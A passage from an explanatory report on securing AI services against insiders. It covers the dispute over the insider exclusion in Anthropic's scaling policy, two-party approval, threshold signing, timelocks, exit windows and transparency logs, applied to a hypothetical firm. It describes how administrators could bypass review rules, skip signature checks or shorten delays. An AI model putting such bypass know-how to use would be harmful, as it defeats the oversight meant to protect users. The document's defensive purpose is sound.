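The best-known dispute about such a boundary concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. Under its ASL-3 security standard, the company was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, listed these attackers, including organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but a footnote to the last term excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the change notes in Anthropic (2026). The company called the revision minor and activated the ASL-3 protections the same month.

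Anthropic defined sophisticated insider risk as coming from someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Basic insider risk comes from someone with neither. Skill plays no part in the distinction, so a junior technician with a standing login counts as a sophisticated risk. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, who have the most direct route to the weights.

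Anthropic said it excluded certain state programmes and about ten very capable non-state groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. The footnote gives no such reason for excluding insiders, and the same reasoning would not easily apply to them, since an employee who stole the weights could pass them to somebody whom the model would help a great deal. Anthropic still had controls on these employees. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control over access to weights and a requirement that cloud partners have their own protections against insiders.

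The argument over cloud staff began when Oliver Habryka, who writes on AI safety, claimed that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which committed it to protecting against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of those companies, backed by a senior executive, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance at about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he objected that Anthropic had still committed to protecting against it.

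Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later said the May revision answered Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He saw everyone with authorised access as one natural category, whoever employed them, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support him. His main worry about models at this level was individuals and small groups of terrorists, so he saw little extra risk from a cloud company's executives.

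Habryka estimated that this reading made 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights, and thought there were fewer such people than insiders at Anthropic itself. The two men turned out to be counting different groups, because the policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights and Karnofsky had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He asked around but still didn't know why the policy used the broader wording.

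His narrower meaning excludes fewer people, but a data-centre executive without authorised access is then no longer an excluded insider. If that executive sends a team to take the weights, the promise about corporate espionage applies again. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite hard to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident. Another participant argued that AWS builds its servers so that its own staff have no technical means of reading customers' data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access have repeatedly defeated such protections, and the participants did not settle the question.

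Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording, because the exclusion depends on the phrase "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' environments separately. The size of the group also affects the risk. If each person had an independent chance of one in a thousand per year of misusing access or losing a login (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 7 per cent for 75 people and about 92 per cent for 2,500. The larger figure is not a forecast, since real cloud staff differ widely in what they can reach, but the gap means that two honest readers of the same footnote could form very different ideas of the risk.

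Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The blogger thezvi writes in a detailed commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that security under version 3 must now protect against insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the industry, so the part about chief executives is advice and not a promise. One of Anthropic's own goals is to keep a central record of critical development work and use AI to search it for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 and was still the latest at the start of July. The notes on the revisions since 3.0 mention no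 change to the treatment of insiders and do not make clear whether cloud staff count as insiders.

### When an exclusion hides the largest risk

A reader can test an exclusion by adding it to the claim. Huang and Singh's claim becomes "no user can reach the private components by writing prompts", which is still useful to a company worried about its users. Quadri's becomes "nobody can secretly rewrite the records, except the operator who holds the key". That is almost no use to a regulator who wants the records because she distrusts the operator.

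Anthropic's old standard falls somewhere between these. It covered criminal gangs but not employees with access to the weights. But as one participant in the dispute pointed out, gangs often work by stealing an employee's login, and a stolen login looks the same to a server as one used by its owner. Phishing-resistant security keys help only against the thief. Once someone has valid access, the defences against both are much the same: a second person's approval, limits on outgoing data, and logs that someone else reads. So a company that actually protects itself against gangs will already have much of the protection it needs against its own staff. If it doesn't have that protection, excluding employees from the standard may also exclude a good part of the threats the company claims to handle.

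Exclusions are worse when nobody chose them. Sherlock trusts an administrator by default if the client writes nothing about her. It also rejects issues that an earlier audit, linked in the contest's description, marked as acknowledged but not fixed. An owner's power to take all the money can therefore be reported once, acknowledged, and left out of the findings of every later contest, which makes the later results look cleaner even though the owner still has that power.

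### What a complete statement contains

Some auditors already publish part of what is needed. OpenZeppelin's *miden multisig cryptography audit* lists each privileged role and what it controls, and adds that the holder of one signing key is often the same party as the operator of the service. That last detail tells a reader where two roles come down to one person. A complete statement about an AI service would cover:

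1. each role that can change the service, the number of people in it and who employs them
2. what each can change, and how many people must act together on the easiest path
3. which failures the company assumes won't happen: malice, coercion, mistakes or stolen keys
4. the worst result for a user if the assumption is wrong
5. who would notice, and whether that person is independent of the role
6. what the company owes its users afterwards
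7. the date, and how users will hear of changes to the statement.

Fennick's might read like this:

> Two people at Fennick, our platform administrator and our founder, can each change the assistant's model, instructions, filters or code without anyone's agreement. Our two release engineers need a colleague's approval for a change, but the platform administrator can switch that rule off. Our cloud provider's staff control the machines the assistant runs on, and we do not know how many of them could alter a running model. We rely on all these people not to misuse their access, give in to threats or improper orders, make a serious mistake, or let anyone else get hold of their logins. If we are wrong, your clients could receive false advice about their tenancies under our usual product name, and someone could lose a home because of it. You would probably not notice the change. The platform administrator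 keeps our logs and receives the alerts about her own account, and nobody else checks them. If we discover an unauthorised change, we will tell you within two working days, and you may end your contract at no cost. We checked this statement on 1 October 2026 and will write to you before we give anyone else these powers.

One objection is that such a statement gives attackers a list of targets. Fennick reduces this danger by publishing roles and numbers but no names. However, Carlos wants key holders publicly known so that their reputations are at stake, and withholding names sacrifices this. In a company of five, withholding names makes little difference, because anyone can find the founder's name on the website.

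A more serious weakness is that the charities can't check any of it, not even that there are only two such people. Putting the statement in the contract helps somewhat, because a false statement would then usually give the charity a legal claim, if it ever found out.

Even so, writing the statement may change what Fennick does. Like any founder, she will dislike sending customers the sentence "Nobody else checks them." She could delete it once she has the logs copied to an account that only the safety lead controls, which might take an afternoon.

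## The case for requiring several people to approve

Copying the logs would help Fennick find out what its platform administrator had done, but only after she had done it. Fennick could also stop her from acting alone by using multi-party authorisation, which requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. A malicious administrator would then have to find an accomplice, and a thief with one stolen login would have to steal another.

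Supporters of requiring several people to approve argue that an employer can never learn enough about one administrator to let a whole service depend on her. They can hold this view without thinking badly of administrators.

### The limits of vetting

RAND cites a US Department of Defense figure on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. RAND uses this to argue for teaching staff to report what they see. But the figure also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases, and it excludes employees who were never caught.

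A background check also covers only the past. RAND cites a newspaper report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. A check done before the threats would probably have found nothing wrong with these people.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits of staff vetting as a reason to require two people for the most sensitive operations. The document is a non-profit task force's preliminary draft of a standard for defending AI models against the most capable states. In the vetting it describes, a company would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would also interview employees in the top two levels and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest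 level and every 13 months at the highest. The draft still calls private vetting "inherently limited" and says companies may need the government's help with it.

### From a 2023 proposal to present practice

In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argued in 2023 that advanced AI needed "two-party control", and that it should cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production systems. Engineers would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to vaults that need two keys and to review rules in medicine, food and finance. It said large technology companies already used two-party control widely and that even small laboratories had the resources for it. It also suggested that governments make two-party control a condition of their contracts with AI companies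 and cloud providers.

RAND's 2024 report turned the idea into one rung of a ladder. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers that each should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the strongest states at SL5. A second approver first appears at SL3, which is also the first level meant to stop insiders. At SL3:

- at least two people approve every update to sensitive code
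- several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each full copy of the weights
- no more than 20 people have the power to make such copies
- nobody has permanent access.

RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass the two-person rule, and lists the usual ways to do it: a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files, and existing flaws in the software. Fennick's review rule doesn't prevent the first two, because its platform administrator can bypass it on GitHub and on the production machines.

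At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights can go through. The wait is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. RAND says its levels are not a compliance standard, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about some details of SL3.

By May 2025 Anthropic had a working two-party system for access to weights. It is harder to tell from these documents how far other leading developers have gone. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for their contributions, but adds that this doesn't necessarily mean they endorse its contents. The acknowledgment is evidence that such people discussed these rules, but it provides little evidence about whether their companies follow them.

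The agreement between RAND and the SL5 draft is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate experts. Both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the same two former security chiefs, one from Google DeepMind and one from Google Cloud. The case for a second approver therefore rests largely on the judgement of a small, overlapping group. These experts know the field well, but their agreement doesn't show how many attacks a second approver has stopped.

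### Anthropic's two-party control

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights goes through four steps, which Anthropic describes in its report on the ASL-3 protections:

1. She logs in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough.
2. She gives a justification for the request.
3. A second party authorises it at the time she asks.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

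The fourth step makes a stolen login much less useful, since on most days the login would give no access. It also leaves the security team with fewer sessions to watch. An investigator can compare the written reason with what the employee did.

The second party approves an engineer's access, but not each thing she does with it. Suppose she asks for two hours to investigate slow responses, and a colleague agrees. Unless other controls limit what she can do or someone watches the session, she could use that time for something else. To prevent that, the colleague would have to approve the specific command or file.

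Anthropic has separate rules for code changes in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews. Every commit (a saved set of changes) must carry a cryptographic signature, which ties it to the holder of a particular key. Named teams own the most critical parts of the code.

Anthropic says the measures as a whole have not slowed its engineers much. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and describes this as an addition to human review. If a company let an AI model's approval count as the second approval, anyone who could change that model's instructions could supply it themselves.

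Anthropic describes its two-party control as authorisation "for model weight access", which stops one employee from replacing the weights only if "access" covers writing as well as reading. The code rules help when replacing the weights requires a change in a protected repository, but they would not catch an adapter sent directly to a running server. Anthropic describes only some of its more than 100 new controls, so it may well have a rule for replacing deployed models that it didn't mention.

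Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to review code with more than one person, to check integrity, and to control who approves access for model deployments. This comes closer to a rule about replacement, though the company doesn't say how many people must approve a deployment. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so there were some ways around its controls in May 2025. An outsider can't tell whether any of them applied to the two-party system.

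### What the standards require

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls that government agencies and many companies choose from. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization". An organisation that adopts this control must require two authorised people to approve any privileged command or other action on a set list before it can run. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of requiring two approvals in emergencies when people must act at once.

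AC-3(2), the dual authorisation control in NIST SP 800-53, requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation chooses which actions to list. A company could list only "delete the customer database" and meet the control, while one person could still replace the model. A customer whose supplier claims to comply with AC-3(2) should therefore ask to see the list.

A companion control, CM-5(4), applies the same idea to changes. According to the copy on myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, two qualified people must approve and implement each change to the components on the organisation's list, and both must be able to tell whether the change correctly implements what was agreed. Fennick's founder would not qualify to approve rollout settings if she couldn't tell a right setting from a wrong one. CM-5(4) is the more useful control against tampering because it covers changes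 and requires approvers who can judge them.

The SL5 draft builds on AC-3(2) by telling companies to focus on operations that involve their most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. It also requires at least one approver of any operation on weights to be a "custodian", someone from the most closely vetted of the five groups. Companies must enforce the rule with technology, either through an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic secret between people. A related rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems.

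Neither text seems to have changed much since. A minor release of NIST's catalogue on 27 August 2025 lists one revision to an existing control, which is not AC-3(2). The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is marked as updated on 4 June 2026 but is still version 0.1.

The rules differ in how well they cover replacement:

| Rule | Copying the weights | Replacing the weights |
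|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 proposal | Covered | Covered, since it includes hosting and deployment |
| Anthropic's two-party control | Covered | Covered if "access" includes permission to write |
| Anthropic's code-change rules | Covered where the code could expose the weights | Covered where the swap goes through a protected repository |
| RAND's SL3 | Several approvers for each full copy | Two approvers where the swap needs a change to sensitive code |
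| NIST's AC-3(2) and CM-5(4) | If the company lists it | If the company lists it |
| SL5 draft | Covered | Probably covered as an operation on weights |

The SL5 draft probably covers replacement because it names integrity among its aims, whereas RAND's report is about theft.

### Approval workflows and signatures that machines check

In an approval workflow, a program keeps a list of approvers and a rule, such as "two of these people must agree". When two of them click "approve", the program makes the change with its own credential. GitHub's review rule, combined with Fennick's deployment program, works this way.

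The weakness is that the program can act alone, so its administrator might add a false approver, lower the required number to one, mark a request as approved, or take the credential and use it elsewhere. The two approvers therefore protect Fennick from everyone except that administrator.

The alternative is a k-of-n threshold that the servers themselves check. Each of n people holds a signing key, ideally on a separate hardware device. To release a model, k of them sign the hashes of its files. The server counts the valid signatures and loads the weights only if there are at least k. An administrator of the website where people discuss releases can delay a release or lose a request, but can't produce a signature without a signing key.

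With a *threshold signature*, the holders instead own shares of one key, and any k of them can jointly produce a single ordinary signature. To see how a secret can be shared, suppose it is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Pick a random slope, say 3, and give the holders the remainders when 7 + 3x is divided by 11, for x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 10, 2 and 5. The first two holders can work out the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which leaves a remainder of 3) and subtract it from 10 to get 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because every possible secret fits her value equally well. For a threshold of k, the straight line is replaced by a curve that k points determine. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 11.

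If the holders of a split key pool their shares to rebuild it, whoever runs the machine they use could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. Threshold signing avoids this because each holder computes part of the signature and the complete key never exists in one place. Having each person sign separately with their own key is simpler and easier to audit, because it shows exactly who signed, which a threshold signature often doesn't.

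### Signing roots and The Update Framework

The servers also need a list of whose signatures to accept. Requiring three signatures would achieve nothing if Fennick's platform administrator could edit the start-up script to accept three keys of her own.

A *signing root* is the top-level set of keys that decides which other keys a machine accepts. The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open design for software updates that puts a threshold on the root itself. At Fennick it would work like this:

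1. Each server starts with a root file. It lists the accepted public keys and gives a threshold for each signing job, including the job of approving the next root file.
2. To release a model, the release signers sign a list of approved files and their hashes. The server accepts the list only if enough different keys have signed it.
3. To add or remove a signer, the root holders publish a new root file. The server accepts it only with enough signatures under the old file's rules and enough under the new file's rules.
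4. The files carry version numbers and expiry dates, and the server rejects a version older than one it has already accepted.

Under the third step, one person cannot take over by editing the list of signers, because enough root holders to meet the root's threshold must sign any change to it. Root holders rarely need to sign, so they can keep their keys offline.

The fourth step matters because a signature stays valid after a model becomes outdated. Without version numbers, an administrator could reinstall a correctly signed model from last year that gives advice based on a tenancy law that has since been repealed. But Fennick also needs new signatures to go back to last week's model after a bad release, which is awkward in an emergency.

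A company can use TUF and still set every signature threshold to one, or let one engineer keep three keys in the same place. TUF also protects only what the server checks. Weight files fit the design easily, but adapters and weights pushed straight into memory are unprotected unless the operator applies the same check to them.

Fennick differs most from blockchain systems. When a multisig approves a change to a blockchain, many computers with different owners check the signatures, and one dishonest operator can't make the others skip the check. Fennick owns all of its servers, so its platform administrator could leave the signatures alone and start a serving program that doesn't check them. A signing root would close only one of the one-person paths that Fennick's test found, the direct change to the signer's name, and only if the administrator couldn't edit the root file or the checking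 program by another route.

Fennick could also require k-of-n signatures for changes to the serving program and the cluster's settings. But somebody would still control the machines that enforce this requirement. Attested hardware tries to solve that problem. Until it does, k-of-n signing mostly protects Fennick from people who can write to its registry or repository but not to its servers.

### How many holders, and how many must agree

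Choosing k and n involves a trade-off between safety and the ability to get anything done. If each holder has the same independent chance p of being compromised during a year, the chance that at least k of n are compromised is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For 2-of-3 with p = 1 per cent, this gives 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.0298 per cent. The same formula gives the chance that enough holders are available, if p stands for the chance of reaching each one. The table assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of compromise and a 95 per cent chance of reaching a holder at any moment. Both figures are invented.

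| Arrangement | Chance that enough holders are compromised in a year | Share of the time that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 90.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0298% | 99.28% |
| 3-of-5 | About 0.00099% | 99.88% |

With 2-of-2 approval, Fennick would be unable to release anything for a total of about 36 days a year. Adding a third holder cuts that to about two and a half days but roughly triples a very small risk. A 3-of-5 threshold does better on both counts, but Fennick has only five employees.

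The gain depends heavily on p, the chance that any one holder is compromised. If p were 10 per cent, 2-of-3 approval would fail with a probability of 2.8 per cent, about a 3.6-fold improvement over a single holder, compared with 34-fold when p is 1 per cent. Joint approval therefore makes vetting and good login security more valuable, even though its supporters argue for it because vetting is weak.

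A large pool of approvers can undo most of the benefit. Many companies let any colleague act as the second person. If any of 50 engineers can propose a change and any other can approve it, the arrangement is 2-of-50. If each engineer has the same 1 per cent chance of being compromised during the year, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 8.9 per cent. That is worse than trusting one carefully chosen person, but much better than letting all 50 act alone, where the chance of at least one compromise is about 39.5 per cent. With RAND's limit of 20 people, a two-person rule would have about a 1.7 per cent chance of failing. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Anthropic's description of its own control includes no figure for how many people can act as the second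 party.

The SL5 draft's custodian rule allows a large pool of approvers with less of the risk. Suppose there are ten approvers, of whom two are custodians with a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year and eight are ordinary staff with a 5 per cent chance (these figures are also invented). If any two can approve a change, the chance that at least two are compromised in a year is about 6 per cent. If one of the two must be a custodian, the chance that a compromised pair could approve a change falls to about 0.34 per cent. But under this rule, no change can go ahead when both custodians are away.

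These results assume that compromises are independent. The real risk would be higher if several signers used the same laptop model and it had a flaw, or if one convincing false request deceived several of them.

Fennick might give signing keys to its founder, its safety lead and one release engineer, and require any two of them to sign. It would be better to leave out the platform administrator, because that person already controls the machines that check the signatures. The safety lead would have to learn enough about the release process to judge what she was signing.

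## The case for delaying and publishing changes

Everyone who can sign at Fennick works there. If the founder persuaded the safety lead to help her approve a cheaper, worse model, the release would have two signatures and the servers would accept it. The charities would find out afterwards or not at all. Approvers can also collude for money, give in to the same pressure or make the same mistake. Supporters of delayed, public changes conclude that the people affected should see a change before it takes effect, while they can still object or leave.

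RAND's 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive code gives colleagues time to notice an attack. A public delay also gives customers that time. On blockchains, developers build such delays with timelock contracts.

### How a timelock contract works

A timelock contract is a program that holds the owner's rights over another program and uses them only after a wait. Suppose the owner of an exchange can change its fees. The developers transfer the ownership to a timelock, and from then on no person can change the fees directly. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, a manual for one such contract, describes the steps that follow:

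1. A proposer schedules an exact change, such as "set the fee to 2 per cent", with a wait at least as long as the contract's minimum. The change joins a public queue.
2. The timer runs. The change's identifier is a hash of its contents, so nobody can substitute a different change without starting again.
3. A canceller can delete the change at any point before somebody carries it out. A proposer may schedule it again, but the timer then restarts.
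4. Once the timer has run out, an executor tells the timelock to make the change. The developers can let anybody do this.

Compound, a lending program governed by the holders of its token, requires a vote before a change can be queued. A proposal gets two days of review and three days of voting, then waits two days in the timelock, so every change takes at least a week. Anyone can queue a proposal that has passed and execute it after the wait, so insiders can't quietly shelve it. Compound describes the pattern as "time-delayed, opt-out", meaning users who dislike a change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

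A delay alone does not let users block a change. In OpenZeppelin's contract, the accounts initially named as proposers automatically become cancellers too. If Fennick had such a contract and named only its own staff, charities that objected to a change would have to either persuade the staff to cancel it or leave. Fennick could also make an association of housing charities a canceller, which would let the association block changes but not make them. The association could also block its own removal, so Fennick would want to choose it carefully.

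OpenZeppelin's manual lists four states for a change: unset, waiting, ready and done. Unlike Compound's list, it has no "expired" state, so an executor can carry out a ready change months later, without fresh notice, after people have forgotten it.

### How delays fail

Some administrators can shorten the delay, but OpenZeppelin's contract requires that change to go through the timelock too. With a seven-day minimum, an administrator needs seven days to cut the wait to zero. Every later change can then take effect immediately, so anyone watching the queue should treat a proposal to shorten the delay as their last warning.

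OpenZeppelin also lets developers appoint an administrator who can assign roles without waiting, to help with the initial set-up, and tells them to give up this role afterwards. An administrator who keeps it cannot shorten the wait, but she can make herself a proposer and remove every canceller in a few minutes. Nobody can then stop what she queues.

A delay also gives little protection if another route avoids it. On the Ethereum and Blast exchanges that Zellic reviewed, upgrades had to go through a timelock, but a separate signer could approve the withdrawal of all the assets. Another route is to replace the timelock. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* warns developers to fix which timelock their program accepts, because otherwise somebody with the right roles could create one with no delay and use that instead. The real delay is therefore the shortest one on any path, just as the test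 for unilateral power depends on the path that needs the fewest people.

Some systems have no delay on any path. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how an attacker pushed a malicious upgrade through at UPCX, a blockchain payments project with no on-chain delay for administrators. It also faults Beanstalk, another blockchain project that was attacked, for having no effective wait after a vote. Attackers on such systems can acquire voting tokens, vote and sell the tokens within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. A wait after the vote would at least have given people time to see the result.

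Fennick's charities would still have had to look for the notice. Centurion Protocol, a small blockchain project, delays changes by at least seven days, and its handbook, *Timelock Operations*, warns that a timelock "is useful only if someone watches it and can cancel". Reviewers there must recompute a change's identifier themselves before the change enters the queue, which should expose any difference between the code they reviewed and the code about to run. The charities have no staff for this work, and a notice on a web page that none of them reads would satisfy a seven-day rule without helping anyone.

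### Exit windows

Users need a delay longer than the time it takes to leave. L2BEAT, a website that rates networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, therefore grades the exit window, which is the upgrade delay minus the time needed to exit. Its *The Risk Rosette Framework* gives a green mark for at least 30 days, yellow for at least seven, and red for anything less. A window counts only if users can exit even when the operators refuse to cooperate.

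L2BEAT also sorts networks into stages of maturity. According to L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), the criteria for upgrades are:

| Stage | Exit window for ordinary upgrades | Emergency council |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No minimum | No requirement |
| 1 | 7 days | May upgrade at once; at least 8 members, 75 per cent of whom must agree |
| 2 | 30 days | May act only on errors that the chain itself can detect |

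The stages measure how much users depend on particular people, not the quality of the code, so a team could easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 network. L2BEAT requires a council's members to be diverse and publicly identified, at least by pseudonym. In April 2026 L2BEAT reduced the minimum time that outsiders must have to dispute a false result at Stage 1 from seven days to five. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* does not mention the exit window, which is a separate Stage 1 minimum.

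Most networks fall well short of these standards. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) found that 86 per cent of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. A timelock alone is not enough. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) gives the example of dYdX, a trading network with a 48-hour upgrade delay, which users could rely on only if they could force a withdrawal within that time.

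The same subtraction works for Fennick. Suppose a charity needs three days to test a new version of the assistant and five days to move to another provider. A seven-day delay leaves 7 − 5 = 2 days in which to decide, one fewer than the test takes. Even a charity that starts testing immediately would finish moving on day eight, after a day on a model it has rejected. Fennick would need a delay of at least eight days, and more to allow for a charity whose manager is on holiday. It would need 12 days to meet L2BEAT's seven-day standard and 35 to meet the 30-day standard.

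The charity needs five days to replace the service but can stop using it immediately, so it can switch the assistant off for the missing day. A depositor doesn't have that option, because the money stays in the contract until the withdrawal goes through.

How often Fennick releases a new version also matters. If it released one every week, each charity would spend three days a week testing, and most would soon stop. A long delay suits a company that makes a few large changes a year. If a company made many small corrections, they would either pile up in the queue or be released without outside testing.

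### How a transparency log works

A waiting period needs a public record of the pending changes, and Fennick must not be able to rewrite that record later. A transparency log provides such a record by combining the hashes of all its entries into a single hash, called the root.

If Fennick's log has four entries, one for each version of its model, Fennick hashes each entry to get A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Then it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which it publishes. Changing any entry changes its hash, the combined hash for its pair, and then the root.

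An *inclusion proof* lets a charity confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. To check version three, the charity computes the hash C from the entry, and Fennick supplies the hashes D and AB. The charity hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root. The proof needs two supplied hashes for a log of four entries and about 20 for a log of a million.

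A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the charity saved the root, AB, when the log had only two entries. Fennick now supplies CD, and the charity hashes its saved AB with it. If the result matches today's root, the first two entries are unchanged and in the same order. If Fennick had rewritten version one, it would have to break the hash function to find a value of CD that produced a match.

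All this works only if someone outside Fennick has saved the old root. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which uses such a log for the tools that AI systems call, makes its guarantee conditional on people preserving and exporting the roots. Fennick could also keep two logs, showing one to the charities and another to an auditor. Each log would pass every check on its own, so a charity and the auditor would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

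For this reason, public logs rely on monitors, who read new entries, and witnesses, who keep and countersign roots. Sigstore, a signing project, has a central log named Rekor. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) did not consider this centralisation a major problem, because the design uses monitors and witnesses. Fennick would have to find its own monitors and witnesses, or use a log that already has them.

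### What publishers sign and log today

Publishers sign models much more often than they log them. The common signing format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that can cover a model's settings and datasets as well as its weights. A publisher can produce the signature with an ordinary private key, a company certificate, or a public or private Sigstore service.

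*Sentry* (2025) explains that verification with Sigstore also relies on a transparency log. Signing with an ordinary key leaves no such public record, so a publisher could sign a special version for a single customer, and the signature would be valid even though nobody else knew the version existed.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signatures. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a checking program. The instructions do not include looking anything up in a log.

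Checking on the receiving side is less advanced. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers do sign models, but that operators still have to set up download checks by hand. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Sigstore tool, also distributed by Red Hat, that adds a verification step to programs with a particular label. Someone who can start a program without the label can probably avoid the check. Sigstore's signing library is also still marked "alpha" in its latest release as of May 2026, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

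Researchers have designed systems that log more. In *Atlas* (2025), software at each stage of training records hashes of the data, the settings and the changing weights, signs them, and sends them to an append-only log that users can check. A charity could learn a good deal from this log about where a model came from, but the system would not make anyone wait before serving the model.

### Putting weights behind a timelock

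Fennick could join the two mechanisms, so that a server loads only a version that has been on public record for long enough:

1. Fennick hashes everything that shapes an answer: the weights as the servers will load them, any adapter, the system prompt, the filter settings and the serving code.
2. It adds the hashes to a public log, emails every charity, and opens the new version for testing.
3. The wait runs. The charities' association, if it is a canceller, can add an entry that cancels the change.
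4. Before loading, each server hashes its own files and checks that the log contains the same hashes, that the entry is old enough, and that nobody has cancelled it.
5. The server refuses everything else, including adapters and weights that someone sends straight into its memory.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a version of the fourth step, in which a server consults a "model ledger" whenever it loads a model. Systems that use the ledger would also keep their own copies of the hashes they have encountered and periodically check that the ledger still contains them.

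The list in the first step has to be long because a hash of the weights covers only the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which is about companies steering a model's answers while it runs, suggests a signed log for changes to the steering, sampling and filtering rules too. The words "as the servers will load them" are needed because many operators compress a model before serving it (quantisation), and the compressed file has a different hash from the one the publisher signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes a "verifiability gap" in the supply of such models.

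A company can log its weights without revealing them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing AI services, a provider publishes a hash that binds it to a particular model while keeping the model secret. A system prompt needs more care because it is short, so an outsider could guess likely wordings and hash each one until one matched. Adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

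Logged versions should also expire. Otherwise Fennick could log 50 variants in January, wait out the delay on all of them, and switch to whichever it liked in June. Every server check would pass, even though no charity would have tested all 50.

Enforcement of the delay is much weaker at Fennick than on a blockchain, where the timelock contract owns the program and thousands of computers with different owners reject any change that skips the wait. Fennick's platform administrator controls the servers that are supposed to reject such changes. She can start one that never checks the log, and the charities would get its answers under the usual name. Proposed remedies include attested hardware and a mathematical proof, sent with each answer, that the published configuration produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide such proofs for closed models, in a form anyone could check on an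 ordinary processor. Until something of this kind works in production, Fennick can only promise to observe the delay, and the log just makes a breach easier to prove once somebody suspects one.

No AI service appears to put a timelock on its weight updates. No large company advertises one, though a small company may use one without publicizing it. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, has a tutorial on adding a timelock to an AI model governed on a blockchain, but the tutorial doesn't show that anyone has done so. The lessons about defects and exit windows therefore all come from systems that hold money, and nobody knows how customers of an AI service would use a waiting period.

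### What users could learn during the wait

When developers propose a change to a blockchain program, a reviewer with the source code can read it and find a line that lets the owner take the money. Reviewers can't read a model's weights this way, because weights are billions of numbers rather than written instructions. The charity can use a hash to identify which weights will be installed, but not to learn what advice the model will give.

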